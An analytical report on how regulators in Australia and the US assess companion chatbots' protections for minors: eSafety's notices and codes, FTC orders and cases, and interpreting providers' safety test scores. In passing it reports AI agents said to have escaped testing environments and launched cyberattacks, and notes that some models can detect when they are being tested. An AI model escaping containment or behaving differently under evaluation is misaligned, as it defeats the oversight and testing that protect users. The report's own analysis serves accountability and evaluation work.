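How a company acts on red-teaming results probably matters more than how many models it tests. Nomi said it had held back models that failed red-teaming for self-harm, and Chai said it had retrained its classifiers. Chub AI said it had changed nothing as a result of red-teaming during the three months. It would be surprising if its testers had found no problems, since the service had no checks on replies and none on prompts about self-harm.

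eSafety found that only Character.AI directed users to help when it detected self-harm in their prompts. Character.AI did this for all users by matching prompts against a list of terms, and for minors it also ran a classifier over the chatbot's replies. Chub AI could not have referred anyone, since it did not look for self-harm in prompts in the first place.

Chai's answers are harder to interpret. eSafety lists it among the services that did not direct users to help. But in reply to a later question, Chai said that when its classifiers flagged a message about self-harm, a separate model took over and provided "resources and de-escalation". eSafety does not explain the difference. It may not have counted those resources as a referral, or Chai may have answered the two questions inconsistently. Anyone with a Chai account could have sent a message about self-harm to see how the service responded.

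All the providers except Chub AI also used customers' past conversations to fine-tune their models, that is, to train them further to behave in a particular way. This makes gaps in filtering more serious, because an undetected harmful conversation can influence later ones. Character.AI and Chai said they screened conversations for all three kinds of content before fine-tuning, and Nomi said it used a classifier for abuse material and self-harm.

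### The missing error rates

eSafety asked each provider for the error rate and confidence score of every tool it used, because a filter can cover every model and still miss most of what it should catch. eSafety defined an error rate as the percentage of predictions that are wrong, and a confidence score as the estimated probability that a given prediction is right. According to eSafety, none of the four providers supplied both figures for all its tools.

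Chub AI had neither figure for any tool. Nomi said it had once had both for some tools, but the numbers were over a year old and it no longer recorded them. It did not know the figures for other tools, and in some cases it cited red-teaming as its way of checking. Nomi's answer suggests that even a company of seven people could produce such numbers when it chose to.

Chai rated each tool's error rate as high, medium or low. eSafety did not publish each tool's rating or what Chai meant by the terms, so a "low" error rate might be one in a thousand or one in ten. Snap's one-word risk ratings had the same weakness. Chai gave no confidence scores, and said that its systems often just flag a message or let it through.

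Character.AI said its methods did not translate into an error rate or a confidence score. It instead measured precision (the share of flagged messages that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful messages that are flagged). It also measured how common harmful content was and how much its classifiers filtered out. This is the best of the four answers because recall is closer than an overall error rate to what a parent would want to know. But eSafety published no values, so the public cannot tell from this answer how well the filters work.

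The question was partly to blame. A confidence score applies to a single prediction, so a classifier that examines a million messages produces a million scores. One score for the whole tool has no obvious meaning, and it makes little sense for a list of banned words. eSafety would probably have learned more by asking what share of harmful test messages each tool missed, who wrote those messages and when the provider last ran the test.

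eSafety didn't press the point in public. It left the missing error rates out of its seven key findings, and stated that the report "does not comment on the effectiveness of these tools". The providers' inability to say how often their filters fail seems at least as important as the number of people they employ, which did make the list.

### What the answers can establish

The answers are much better evidence that a safeguard was missing than that one worked. A company has little reason to falsely tell a regulator that it has no safety staff or doesn't check replies for abuse material, so these admissions are credible even though eSafety did no technical tests. Character.AI's statement that it ran classifiers on every relevant model serves its own interest, and the main reason to believe it is the penalty for a false answer.

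Chub AI's response to eSafety shows that an accurate-sounding answer may be weak evidence of protection. The company said that from July 2025 it had "completely blocked" all adult or explicit companions for users in Australia. The block existed, but Australians who searched for some of these companions saw a message that the law restricted content in their country, followed by the advice "Please use a VPN". A VPN is software that can make a user appear to be in another country, which would let them get round the block.

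eSafety's verdict that the services were failing to protect children from sexually explicit content goes slightly further than the answers do. They show that the services lacked basic protections and that children could reach adult features, but not how often a chatbot sent explicit material to a child. Under a standard of reasonable steps, that is enough to justify criticism.

The answers may also have exposed breaches of other rules. eSafety says Australian standards require companion providers to report child abuse material, but neither Chai nor Nomi said it had reported any to an enforcement authority or to the US clearing house for such reports. In its summary, eSafety criticises this without calling it a breach, and says the findings will inform its enforcement work.

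In a later statement marking ten years in the role, Inman Grant similarly argued that company policies and assurances are not enough to establish whether safeguards work, according to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*. She wants regulators to have the skills and legal powers to examine the systems for themselves.

### What the providers changed

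By March 2026 all four services had changed or promised changes, and eSafety called the moves "positive developments":

- **Character.AI** introduced age assurance (any method of verifying, estimating or inferring a user's age) for Australian users in early 2026, and removed chat from its service for under-18s.
- **Chub AI** withdrew from Australia by blocking users whose internet address showed that they were there.
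- **Chai** ended free access to chat in Australia as of 8 March 2026 and now requires a paid subscription.
- **Nomi** promised further age assurance. It also added a hidden instruction telling every companion to reject child abuse material and encouragement of self-harm.

Biometric Update's *Companion chatbots not doing enough to protect kids* reports that Inman Grant singled out Character.AI for "taking important steps to uplift its safety practices". These changes affected far more children than a better-written answer would have, and they are probably the most useful result of the exercise. It is less clear how much the notices contributed to them. eSafety dates Chub AI's withdrawal to 1 October 2025, two weeks before it issued the notices, although it also says that Chub AI decided to leave while eSafety was engaging with providers. Chai ended free access the day before new legal duties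 took effect.

None of the changes shows that a service is now safe for minors. Chub AI's withdrawal keeps most Australian children off the service but does not make it safer, and its users had already read the advice about VPNs. Chai's subscription is a barrier to children without a bank card, but it does not verify age, and a teenager who pays gets the same chatbot as before unless Chai has improved it in other ways.

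Character.AI's change is the most substantial, but its effect depends on how well the company identifies minors. During the reporting period, a 15-year-old who gave a true age got a version with stricter filters and fewer characters. Now the same teenager can chat only by passing as an adult, which would give them the adult version, whose filters were less strict. Most minors are better off if the age checks work, but if many teenagers get past them, some will be using a chatbot with weaker protections than the one they had in 2025.

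Nomi's hidden instruction is a more direct attempt to change what the chatbot writes. But a model may not follow the instruction reliably, particularly when a user spends an hour trying to get around it, and eSafety reports no measurements from before and after Nomi added the instruction. The notices also required only one report, so eSafety would have to ask again to find out whether the coverage figures had improved.

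### The codes that took effect in March 2026

Australia's Age-Restricted Material Codes are binding, unlike the expectations behind the notices, and most of them have been in force since 9 March 2026. Industry drafted the codes, and eSafety registered three in June 2025 and the remaining six that September (Medianet, 2025). They cover material that is lawful for adults but unsuitable for children. Separate rules cover unlawful content such as child abuse material. One of these, the *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024), lets the Commissioner require compliance reports.

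eSafety's *Schedule 5* (2025), the code for messaging, dating and gaming services, includes rules for companion chatbots built into those services. The provider must assess the risk that the chatbot will generate each of five kinds of material: pornography, other highly explicit sexual material, self-harm material, high-impact violence, and instructions for violence. A high risk puts the chatbot in Tier 1 for that material, a moderate risk in Tier 2 and a low risk in Tier 3. A chatbot that exists mainly to produce one of these kinds of material is automatically in Tier 1 for that kind.

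The provider must write down its method before it starts, use people with relevant expertise, and record the reasons for its result. It must consider how many Australian children use the service each month and how likely they are to seek out such material. The one-word ratings in Snap's early DPIAs would fail these requirements. The code is more lenient than UK law on timing, though. If a change to the service triggers the duty, such as adding a companion to a messaging app that had none, the provider must do the assessment as soon as practicable, and no later than six months after the change takes effect.

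In Tier 1, the provider must check users' ages before it lets them use the chatbot or generate the material in question, as far as technically feasible and reasonably practicable. It must also test and monitor whether the age checks work. In Tier 2, the provider must either check ages in the same way or build systems that prevent the chatbot from generating the material, regularly test its models for that risk, and promptly fix any problems the tests reveal.

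The code requires providers to test what a chatbot can generate only if the chatbot is in Tier 2 and they choose not to check ages. A Tier 1 chatbot is by definition more likely to produce harmful material, yet its provider need not test its replies under these rules as long as it keeps children out, on the reasoning that adults may lawfully see the material. But a child who gets past the age check can then use the riskiest kind of chatbot, and its provider may not have tested what that child will see.

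eSafety describes the Australian codes and standards as requiring regular testing "with documented results and improvements over time". That goes well beyond what it asked for in October 2025, when a provider could comply by admitting that it had no figures. Still, Schedule 5 sets no pass mark for the tests and does not say how a provider should run them. A company could test its model with 50 prompts or 50,000.

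eSafety can ask for a report in which the provider sets out its risk assessment, the steps it has taken and why they are appropriate. The first of these reports cannot fall due until 12 months after the code took effect, so none will arrive before March 2027. After that, eSafety can require one from each service at most once a year.

eSafety's *Schedule 4 Social Media Services Core Features Online Safety Code* (2026) covers social media and also treats companion chatbots separately from the rest of the service. eSafety's *Schedule 6* (2025) covers "designated internet services", a broad category of websites and apps that includes some generative AI services. All of these codes are about types of material, and emotional dependence is not among the five listed in Schedule 5. However, the lower house of parliament has backed an amendment to separate legislation that would cover chatbots designed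 to encourage emotional dependence, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*.

### Enforcement since March 2026

eSafety promised to act against "systemic non-compliance" in eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*. Its first targets among AI services were not companions. On 19 May 2026 it directed a provider to comply with the code for designated internet services because it had no appropriate age checks, as eSafety's *Notice Directing Compliance with Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2026) records. The service let people upload photographs of real people and generate sexually explicit fakes of them, according to eSafety (2026). In June eSafety gave another generative AI service until 16 July to comply with the same code. If a provider ignores such a direction, eSafety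 can ask the Federal Court to impose a penalty.

The case closest to companion chatbots is a 6 November entry in eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes*. An unnamed service failed to carry out risk assessments under two clauses of Schedule 5, including clause 4.2(b), which requires an assessment of a companion chatbot feature. The service also failed to give eSafety information about its risk profile when asked. This appears to be the first breach of the companion-specific rules that eSafety has listed.

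The list names none of the four providers that received notices in October 2025. Several names are withheld on public safety grounds, so one of the four could be among them, but nothing published suggests this.

In each of these AI cases, eSafety acted because a company's age checks (in May and June) or risk assessment (in November) were absent or plainly inadequate. Such breaches are fairly easy to establish, because an investigator can open the website to see whether it asks for proof of age, and can check whether the company has a written assessment. It would be much harder to establish a breach by a companion provider that has both but whose filters fail one time in ten. eSafety would first need to know the failure rate, and in 2025 none of the four companies gave it a rate that outsiders could check.

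## Company records and proof behind safety claims: the FTC

eSafety mostly asked companion providers to describe their safeguards. A month earlier, the FTC had used 6(b) orders, its tool for studies, to demand the records behind such descriptions from seven companies, including test results, complaints, experiments on users and revenue figures.

The FTC can also start from a company's advertising. A company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim about its product before making it, so a company that promises safety can need evidence that no other US rule requires.

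### What the 6(b) orders demand

The FTC announced the orders on 11 September 2025 and sent them to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, which makes Grok. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) defines an AI companion as any program that uses generative AI and can simulate human-like communication, for example by offering emotional support, educational advice or entertainment. The definition covers assistant chatbots such as ChatGPT as well as Character.AI.

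| Subject | Main records demanded |
|---|---|
| Testing before release | Methods, measures and thresholds for each version; job title of the person who approved its release |
| Monitoring after release | How the company looked for harm; results of testing its safeguards; safeguards it removed |
| Research | Studies and experiments linking the product to harm or to the time people spend on it |
| Complaints | Monthly totals by topic and age group; the complaints themselves, without names; concerns raised by staff |
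| Revenue and use | Monthly revenue by source and age group; time spent per day and per session |
| Characters | How the company designs, approves and withdraws them; the 100 most popular each year in each age group |
| Sexual content | How the company decided what to allow; how common such replies to minors are |
| Age limits | Methods used, considered and rejected; tests of those methods; action taken when a user seems to be a child |

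For most of these subjects, the FTC wanted a written account and "Documents sufficient to show" the facts, a legal phrase that leaves the company some choice over which documents to send. But it demanded every relevant document about complaints and about concerns raised by employees or contractors.

Under the FTC's order, documents include drafts, earlier versions, internal chat messages and work files on employees' own devices. They also include anything a document links to, apart from public websites. Snap removed the links to internal documents from the risk assessments it gave the ICO. The FTC's order would have required it to supply the linked documents too.

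Most of the questions cover the period since 1 January 2022, but those on research and age limits have no starting date. An official who prepared or supervised the response must swear to it.

### Safety against engagement

A policy document lists the safeguards a company has adopted, but the FTC also asked which ones the company had considered or tested and then rejected, and why. Combined with the figures on use and revenue, the answers could show whether a company knew about a risk to teenagers and accepted it to keep them chatting.

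Suppose a provider runs an A/B test of a reminder telling teenagers to take a break after an hour, comparing users who see it with users who don't. The reminder cuts late-night use by a fifth, and the provider drops it. Its published policy could still truthfully describe all its other wellbeing tools. The FTC would have the test, the stated reason for dropping the reminder and the monthly revenue from teenagers. It also asked for investor presentations. If the provider blamed technical problems but was promising investors longer sessions at the time, the FTC would have good reason to doubt its explanation.

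The FTC asked for the median time users spend per day and the 95th percentile, which only one user in twenty exceeds. A typical teenager might spend ten minutes a day with a chatbot while one in twenty spends more than four hours. The median alone would not show this heavy use, though these teenagers are the most likely to be dependent on the chatbot.

The FTC also asked how many people in each age group had switched on optional settings such as parental controls. A company can describe a control accurately even if hardly any families use it.

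The definition of harm is broad too, with "negative impact" meaning any actual or potential adverse effect connected with a chatbot's replies, design or use, including excessive use. Emotional dependence clearly fits, although it is not among the five kinds of material in Australia's Schedule 5 code.

These records still depend on what each company chose to investigate. A company that never studied whether teenagers became dependent on its chatbot would have no worrying results to submit, and could look better than a competitor that studied the question carefully and found a problem. The FTC partly allowed for this by asking how each company decided which harms to monitor. A poor answer would show a lack of care, but not how many teenagers had become dependent.

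The age figures have a similar weakness. A 15-year-old who claimed to be 19 may appear in a company's records as a young adult, which would understate use by minors. Companies will also be hard to compare, because each may define a chat session and set thresholds for releasing a product differently. The order does not include any FTC testing of the chatbots.

### What has come of the study

By early December 2026 the FTC had published no report from the study and announced no enforcement action, order or settlement based on it. The companies originally had 45 days to respond, but the FTC invited them to discuss narrowing its demands. It has not published any changes it agreed to, so the records it receives may cover less than the list above.

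In June 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the companies were cooperating and already sending data. He said a 6(b) study usually takes about five years, but he expected to release this one "sometime next year" (2027). He had kept the number of companies small so that the report would not describe an industry that had since changed beyond recognition.

Character Technologies, one of the seven, removed open-ended chat for under-18s in 2025 and filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026).

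No one outside the FTC can therefore know which records, if any, have persuaded it that a chatbot protects minors, or whether it has checked any of them. The report may not settle this either, because the FTC promised to present confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form. For example, readers might learn that two companies dropped a safeguard because it reduced use, but not which companies they were.

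Ferguson hopes Congress and state legislatures will use the study's findings. At least seven states had already restricted how chatbots interact with minors by the time of his interview, so the study will come too late to shape those states' first laws. He also plans to use it to decide on enforcement. "I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement," he told MLex. He thinks the companies' answers will show what consumers expect from chatbots, which would help the FTC judge whether the companies' claims are false.

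The FTC ordered the companies to hand over their statements about what their chatbots can do, what risks the chatbots carry and whether minors may use them, and anything they told app stores to obtain an age rating. The FTC could then compare each claim with the company's own records of tests and complaints.

### What "safe for teens" would need behind it

Under the FTC's 1984 policy statement on evidence for advertising, a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. The amount of evidence required depends on the kind of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field would consider reasonable. If the advertisement refers to a particular kind of proof, as in "tests show", the company must have at least that proof.

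This lets the FTC argue either that a claim is false or that the company had no adequate basis for making it. The second argument does not require the FTC to show that the chatbot harmed a child. A company also could not rely on tests it ran after the FTC contacted it, whereas the ICO accepted a risk assessment that Snap finished almost nine months after launching My AI.

The FTC considers how a reasonable member of the intended audience would understand a claim, including what it implies. A parent would probably take "safe for teens" to mean, at the least, that the chatbot will not have sexual conversations with a 14-year-old or encourage one to self-harm. A provider therefore seems to have a weak defence if it argues that the phrase is untestable sales talk, like "the friendliest chatbot".

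A written policy against such replies would be weak evidence for the claim, because it shows only what the company wants the chatbot to do. Test conversations would be much better evidence, as long as the testers used teen accounts and the version of the chatbot that teenagers get. The company would also need to repeat the tests after a major update, since the old results would come from a different product.

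The number of tests also matters. If a company ran 300 representative conversations and found no failures, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At 100,000 conversations with teenagers a day, that would mean up to 1,000 failures. The FTC has not set a required number of tests for chatbots, so it is unclear whether it would accept 300 clean conversations as a reasonable basis for a safety claim. It probably shouldn't, because the harm could be serious and more tests are cheap to run.

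The main weakness of this approach is that a company can avoid it by promising less. "Built with teens in mind" commits a provider to very little, and a provider that says nothing about teenagers has no claim to prove. The FTC can still challenge a practice as unfair, but it must then show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it.

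### The NGL Labs case

The FTC brought both deception and unfairness claims against NGL Labs, a California company whose app lets people receive anonymous messages. The company had promised that AI would protect minors, though the app is not a chatbot and the AI at issue was a filter that was supposed to catch bullying.

According to the FTC, NGL marketed its app as a "safe space for teens" and said it used "world class AI content moderation". In guidance for other businesses, the FTC (2024) said NGL had assured wary parents that this moderation could filter out harmful language and bullying. The filtering claim is easier to test than "world class" because a tester can send a bullying message and see whether the filter removes it.

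The law firm post *FTC Introduces Novel Ban in Its Settlement with NGL Labs* describes the evidence against the claim. Parents and educators had complained that students used the app to send threats and sexually explicit messages, and media outlets that tried the app had reported that the harms its AI was meant to prevent were rampant. The complaint alleged that NGL changed neither its marketing nor its AI in response. According to Inside Privacy, the complaint also alleged that the company knew bullying was common and that its technology was not filtering it out.

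The FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney's Office jointly alleged that NGL's moderation claim was deceptive because explicit and bullying messages got past the filters, according to Perkins Coie. They separately challenged NGL's marketing to children and teenagers as unfair. The deception charge therefore alleged that the claim was false, rather than that NGL lacked a reasonable basis for it. The authorities did not need an error rate to argue this, because the complaints and outside tests already contradicted such a broad promise.

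NGL settled in July 2024. It agreed to pay $5 million and to stop offering the app to anyone under 18, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Reached settlement in FTC lawsuit against NGL Labs*. Because the company settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

A chatbot provider that advertised in the same way would face much the same risk, but the evidence might be harder to find. A teenager who is enjoying a sexual conversation with a companion chatbot may tell nobody, whereas a student who receives a threat has an obvious reason to complain. The FTC would therefore probably depend more on the provider's own tests and logs.

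Such a case would fit the approach Ferguson described to MLex of applying existing law on deception, unfairness and false advertising. Under him, the FTC has settled with Workado over claims about its AI-text detector and finalised an order against DoNotPay over its "robot lawyer". It also set aside an earlier order against Rytr, whose AI tool people had used to write fake reviews, because it thought the original complaint unduly burdened innovation. A provider that makes a false promise about teenagers is therefore more likely to face action than one whose chatbot other people misuse.

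### The complaint about Snap's My AI

In January 2025 the FTC sent the Justice Department a complaint about the alleged "risks and harms" that Snap's My AI chatbot posed to young users. The investigation grew out of a check on whether Snap was obeying a 2014 settlement, according to the *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2025). The agency said it had found "reason to believe" that Snap was violating the law or about to do so. That finding is enough to bring a complaint, but it is not a ruling that Snap broke the law.

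The FTC has to refer a case to the Justice Department if it wants civil penalties or if a company has violated a settlement, as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Refers Snap Case Over AI Chatbot to Justice Department* (2025) explains. All three Democratic commissioners voted to refer the Snap case. The FTC recorded the two Republicans, Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, as absent from the vote on announcing the referral.

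The announcement came four days before President Trump took office, and he had already chosen Ferguson to lead the agency. Ferguson argued in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) that the complaint misread the FTC Act and conflicted with the First Amendment. He said he could not analyse the complaint's "many problems" in detail while its text was secret.

Snap told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that the complaint "lacks concrete evidence" and identifies no tangible harm. The FTC did not publish the complaint, so outsiders cannot judge whether Snap was right.

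The Justice Department let its deadline pass without acting, and the complaint went back to the FTC. Snap's *2025 Annual Report* says that the FTC has taken no further action and that Snap has no indication it will. *Snap tells investors 'no indication' of FTC action over 'My AI' chatbot* (Swift, 2025) reports that the company had already told investors this in November 2025. By then, Ferguson's FTC had ordered Snap to hand over records on its chatbot for the 6(b) study, so the agency may still learn more about My AI.

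The ICO's finding that Snap's revised risk assessment complied with UK law is compatible with the FTC's allegation about the same product, because Snap could have described a risk well enough for the ICO and still exposed teenagers to it.

The outcomes differ more in what the public can learn from them. The ICO published its reasons, whereas the FTC published an accusation without the evidence, and the case then stalled without explanation. Ferguson's public objections were about law and free speech, so the FTC's inaction doesn't show that it examined My AI and found it safe.

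His First Amendment objection also helps explain why the FTC may prefer to challenge advertising. A company can argue that the Constitution protects what its chatbot writes, but the Constitution doesn't protect the company's misleading claims about its product.

### The 2026 demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies since that summer over possible risks to consumers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reports that the investigation came amid wider concern about advanced AI, after Anthropic and OpenAI said their AI agents had escaped testing environments and carried out cyberattacks.

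The FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

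Unlike the 6(b) study, this investigation concerns possible violations of the FTC Act and could lead to civil penalties. The FTC also planned to request information from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). Records from an outside evaluator would let the FTC check some of what the companies tell it. The 6(b) orders cover outside research only if the company knows about it and has obtained it.

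Little of this appears to concern minors. The early reports did not identify the specific conduct under investigation, and the incidents that prompted concern involved cyberattacks by AI agents. Questions about safeguards and privacy could extend to teenagers, but the FTC has not said that they do. The 2025 order separately requires OpenAI to answer questions about minors. Anthropic did not receive such an order, and nothing public shows that the FTC has asked it how it protects users under 18.

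## Test results and red-team records

The FTC ordered seven companies to hand over their chatbot test results but has not published those results. Some providers voluntarily publish results in system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. A test score is more direct evidence than a policy or a risk rating because it reflects what the chatbot did when someone raised a dangerous subject. Its value depends on who raised the subject, how long they kept talking and who judged the replies.

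### How providers test a chatbot

In the simplest test, a tester sends the chatbot one message, such as a request for ways to hide an eating disorder, and grades the reply. A provider can run thousands of these tests cheaply and repeat them after every update. The provider also needs to ask harmless questions on the same subjects, because otherwise a chatbot that refused to discuss food would get a perfect safety score. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also includes ambiguous messages, such as indirect expressions of distress.

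Teenagers may reveal a problem only gradually, so providers also test long conversations in which a second language model plays the user. For the tests in Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, policy experts specified each simulated user's persona, aims and tactics, and an older Claude model wrote the messages. Unlike a fixed script, the simulated user reacts to each reply, but it may not sound much like a child. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a language model played children aged 7 to 11. Human annotators rated 100 of its questions and found 70% clearly childlike, 26% slightly off and 4% not childlike at all.

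Someone then has to grade the replies. Clinicians are well qualified to do it, but they are slow and often disagree. Platformer reported that OpenAI's panel of physicians and psychologists disagreed as much as 29% of the time about whether a reply was desirable.

Testers usually need a language model to grade thousands of conversations. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how chatbots treat teenagers with mental health problems, compared its automated grader with clinicians. The grader matched the clinicians' majority view on 91% of 612 judgements, but most of those were about whether a safety criterion applied to the conversation. On 58 judgements of the chatbots' replies, agreement was 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A grader like this can detect a fall in the failure rate from 43% to 25%, but it probably cannot distinguish a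 rate of 1% from a rate of 2%.

Red-team testers deliberately try to get bad replies, so the number they get does not estimate how often ordinary users will see one.

### Failure rate, precision, recall and prevalence

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 replies that a companion chatbot drafts for teenagers are sexual. A classifier checks every draft and blocks 150, of which 80 are sexual and 70 are innocent. The other 20 sexual replies reach teenagers.

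| Measure | What it describes | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of drafts that are sexual | 100 ÷ 10,000 | 1% |
| Recall | Share of sexual drafts that the classifier blocks | 80 ÷ 100 | 80% |
| Precision | Share of blocked drafts that are sexual | 80 ÷ 150 | 53% |
| Failure rate | Share of all replies that are sexual and reach a teenager | 20 ÷ 10,000 | 0.2% |

The error rate that eSafety asked the companion providers for counts every wrong prediction. This classifier made 90 mistakes in 10,000 replies, so its error rate is 0.9%. A classifier that blocked nothing would miss all 100 sexual replies and have an error rate of 1%. The rates are almost the same, although the first classifier stops 80 sexual replies and the second stops none. The providers could therefore have answered eSafety's question in full without revealing much about how well they protected anyone.

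Precision can mislead too, because it depends on how common sexual drafts are in the test set. If the provider tested the same classifier on 1,000 sexual drafts and 1,000 innocent ones, the classifier would block about 800 of the sexual drafts and 7 of the innocent ones. Its precision would be 99%, even though the classifier had not improved.

A provider's reported failure rate also depends on whether it counts replies or whole conversations. If a chatbot failed in 1% of its replies, and each reply were independent of the others, about 18% of its 20-reply conversations would contain at least one failure.

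Even a rare problem can involve many people. In late 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm. The Decoder put that at 1.2 million people of all ages. If ChatGPT responded badly to 1% of them, that would be 12,000 people a week.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a provider reports that its chatbot passed all 1,000 of its tests. If the true failure rate were 0.3%, the chance of passing 1,000 independent tests in a row would be 0.997^1,000, or about 5%, and at higher failure rates it would be even lower. The provider can therefore rule out a rate above about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but it cannot rule out 0.2% or 0.1%. A rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 failures in a million similar conversations.

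If a chatbot passes every test, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about three divided by the number of tests. A provider would need about 300,000 independent conversations without a failure to show, at that confidence level, that the chatbot fails less than once in 100,000 conversations.

Few test sets contain independent conversations, because testers usually generate many from each scenario. Mock and colleagues turned 106 scenarios into 983 versions. If a chatbot had passed all 983, the formula would give an upper limit of 0.3% on its failure rate. But if the versions of a scenario always passed or failed together, the test would count as only 106 independent conversations, and the limit would rise to 2.8%. The right limit is probably between the two.

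Real conversations are not independent either. The same teenager may come back every night to a chatbot that remembers what they said. The 3,000 failures could affect 3,000 teenagers once each, or 100 teenagers 30 times each. A failure rate does not distinguish between the two cases, but a teenager who hears 30 times that nobody else understands them is in much more danger than one who hears it once.

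Test sets also differ from ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for an August update to ChatGPT, explains that OpenAI built its tests around cases its models were handling badly. The reported failure rates may therefore be much higher than those in everyday use. Tests with simulated teenagers could instead understate failure rates. The simulated teenagers in the SAFE-Teen study stopped after at most 20 exchanges, whereas a real teenager may talk to a companion chatbot for months and learn from friends how to get round its filters. Some models can also detect that they are being tested.

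So nobody can simply apply the 0.3% limit to a live service, and it is unclear whether the limit is too high or too low. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of failures in its alignment tests, which check whether the model behaves as its developers intend, does not establish reliability across settings.

### OpenAI's scores for teenagers

OpenAI compared the August and October versions of GPT-5 in October 2025. On difficult cases, the score for sexual content involving minors rose from 0.906 to 0.959, the score for self-harm intent from 0.874 to 0.933, and the score for emotional reliance from 0.507 to 0.976. OpenAI can evidently change a behaviour quickly once it measures it. But if the company trained the model on cases like those in the test, the scores may exaggerate the improvement for users.

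Those tests covered users of all ages. OpenAI published its first scores against its stricter standards for under-18s in August 2026, using difficult examples derived from real use. Higher scores are better, and 1 is perfect:

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 |
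| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 0.725 | 0.865 |
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 |

OpenAI described this as strong performance, although the new model still fell short in nearly one in five of the difficult eating disorder cases. It also reported no statistically significant differences from the earlier versions, meaning that chance could explain any differences. That is odd, because the eating disorder score rose by 17 points, which would be significant on a standard statistical test unless there were fewer than about 50 independent examples. OpenAI gives no sample sizes beside the scores, so readers cannot tell whether the test was very small or the statement was careless.

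The same document reports other results on self-harm that conflict with each other. In simulated long conversations with users of any age, the score fell from 0.967 to 0.901, a drop that OpenAI called statistically significant. On its standard self-harm test the score barely changed, and trials with live users showed no increase in undesirable replies. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

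A provider in this position could truthfully report only the teenage self-harm score, which went up, and the regulator would then have no reason to ask about long conversations.

The live and offline results may differ because they measure different things. In its November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI said that live measurements show how common a problem is among users, while its offline tests come closer to the worst case. Those tests typically use very long conversations that already contain bad replies from earlier models. A short live trial might miss a change that affects only these extreme conversations. A few teenagers do have such conversations, so a clean live trial is not a good reason to dismiss a worse offline score.

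In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six under-18 categories, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. OpenAI ran these tests with its under-18 protections in place, so the results do not cover teenagers whom ChatGPT has misclassified as adults.

### Anthropic's scores and the effect of longer conversations

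Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 in two settings. One was the API, the connection through which other companies build products on the model. The other was its own app, Claude.ai, which adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users do not normally see. The figures show how often the model behaved acceptably, with Anthropic's margins of error for the longer tests:

| Test | API, no system prompt | Claude.ai |
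|---|---|---|
| Child safety, single message | 99.90% | 99.98% |
| Child safety, whole conversation | 84% (± 6) | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm, single message | 99.30% | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm, whole conversation | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Disordered eating, single message | 95.69% | 99.43% |

On the API, the model handled 99.3% of single messages about self-harm acceptably, but only 60% of conversations. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because one bad reply fails a whole conversation. The simulated users could also try tactics over several messages. Even so, a regulator that saw only the single-message score would greatly overestimate how well the model handles self-harm.

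The single-message test did not identify the models that did best in conversation. Of the five Claude models compared, Mythos 5 had the highest score on single messages about self-harm and the lowest in whole conversations, at 54%. The margins of error are wide, so the conversation ranking could be partly chance, but these results provide no evidence that a good score on single messages predicts good behaviour later in a conversation.

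The wide margins suggest the conversation tests were small. If Anthropic used the usual 95% margins, a result of 60% plus or minus 14 points implies about 47 independent conversations, and the child safety result on the API implies about 140. If Claude.ai's perfect score for child safety also came from 140 conversations, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2%.

None of these figures describes a service for minors, because Claude.ai is only for adults. "Child safety" here also largely means refusing to help adults abuse or groom children or produce images of abuse. A perfect score is welcome, but it does not show how the model would respond to a 15-year-old who wanted a sexual role-play.

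The higher scores on Claude.ai also matter to companies that build chatbots on someone else's model. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that an earlier pair of models had become worse in some respects at discussing suicide and self-harm, and that it had largely fixed the problem by updating Claude.ai's system prompt. A companion chatbot provider using the same models through the API would not get that fix automatically. It could quote Anthropic's scores for the app, but would need to test its own chatbot to find out whether they applied.

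### Academic tests for children and teenagers

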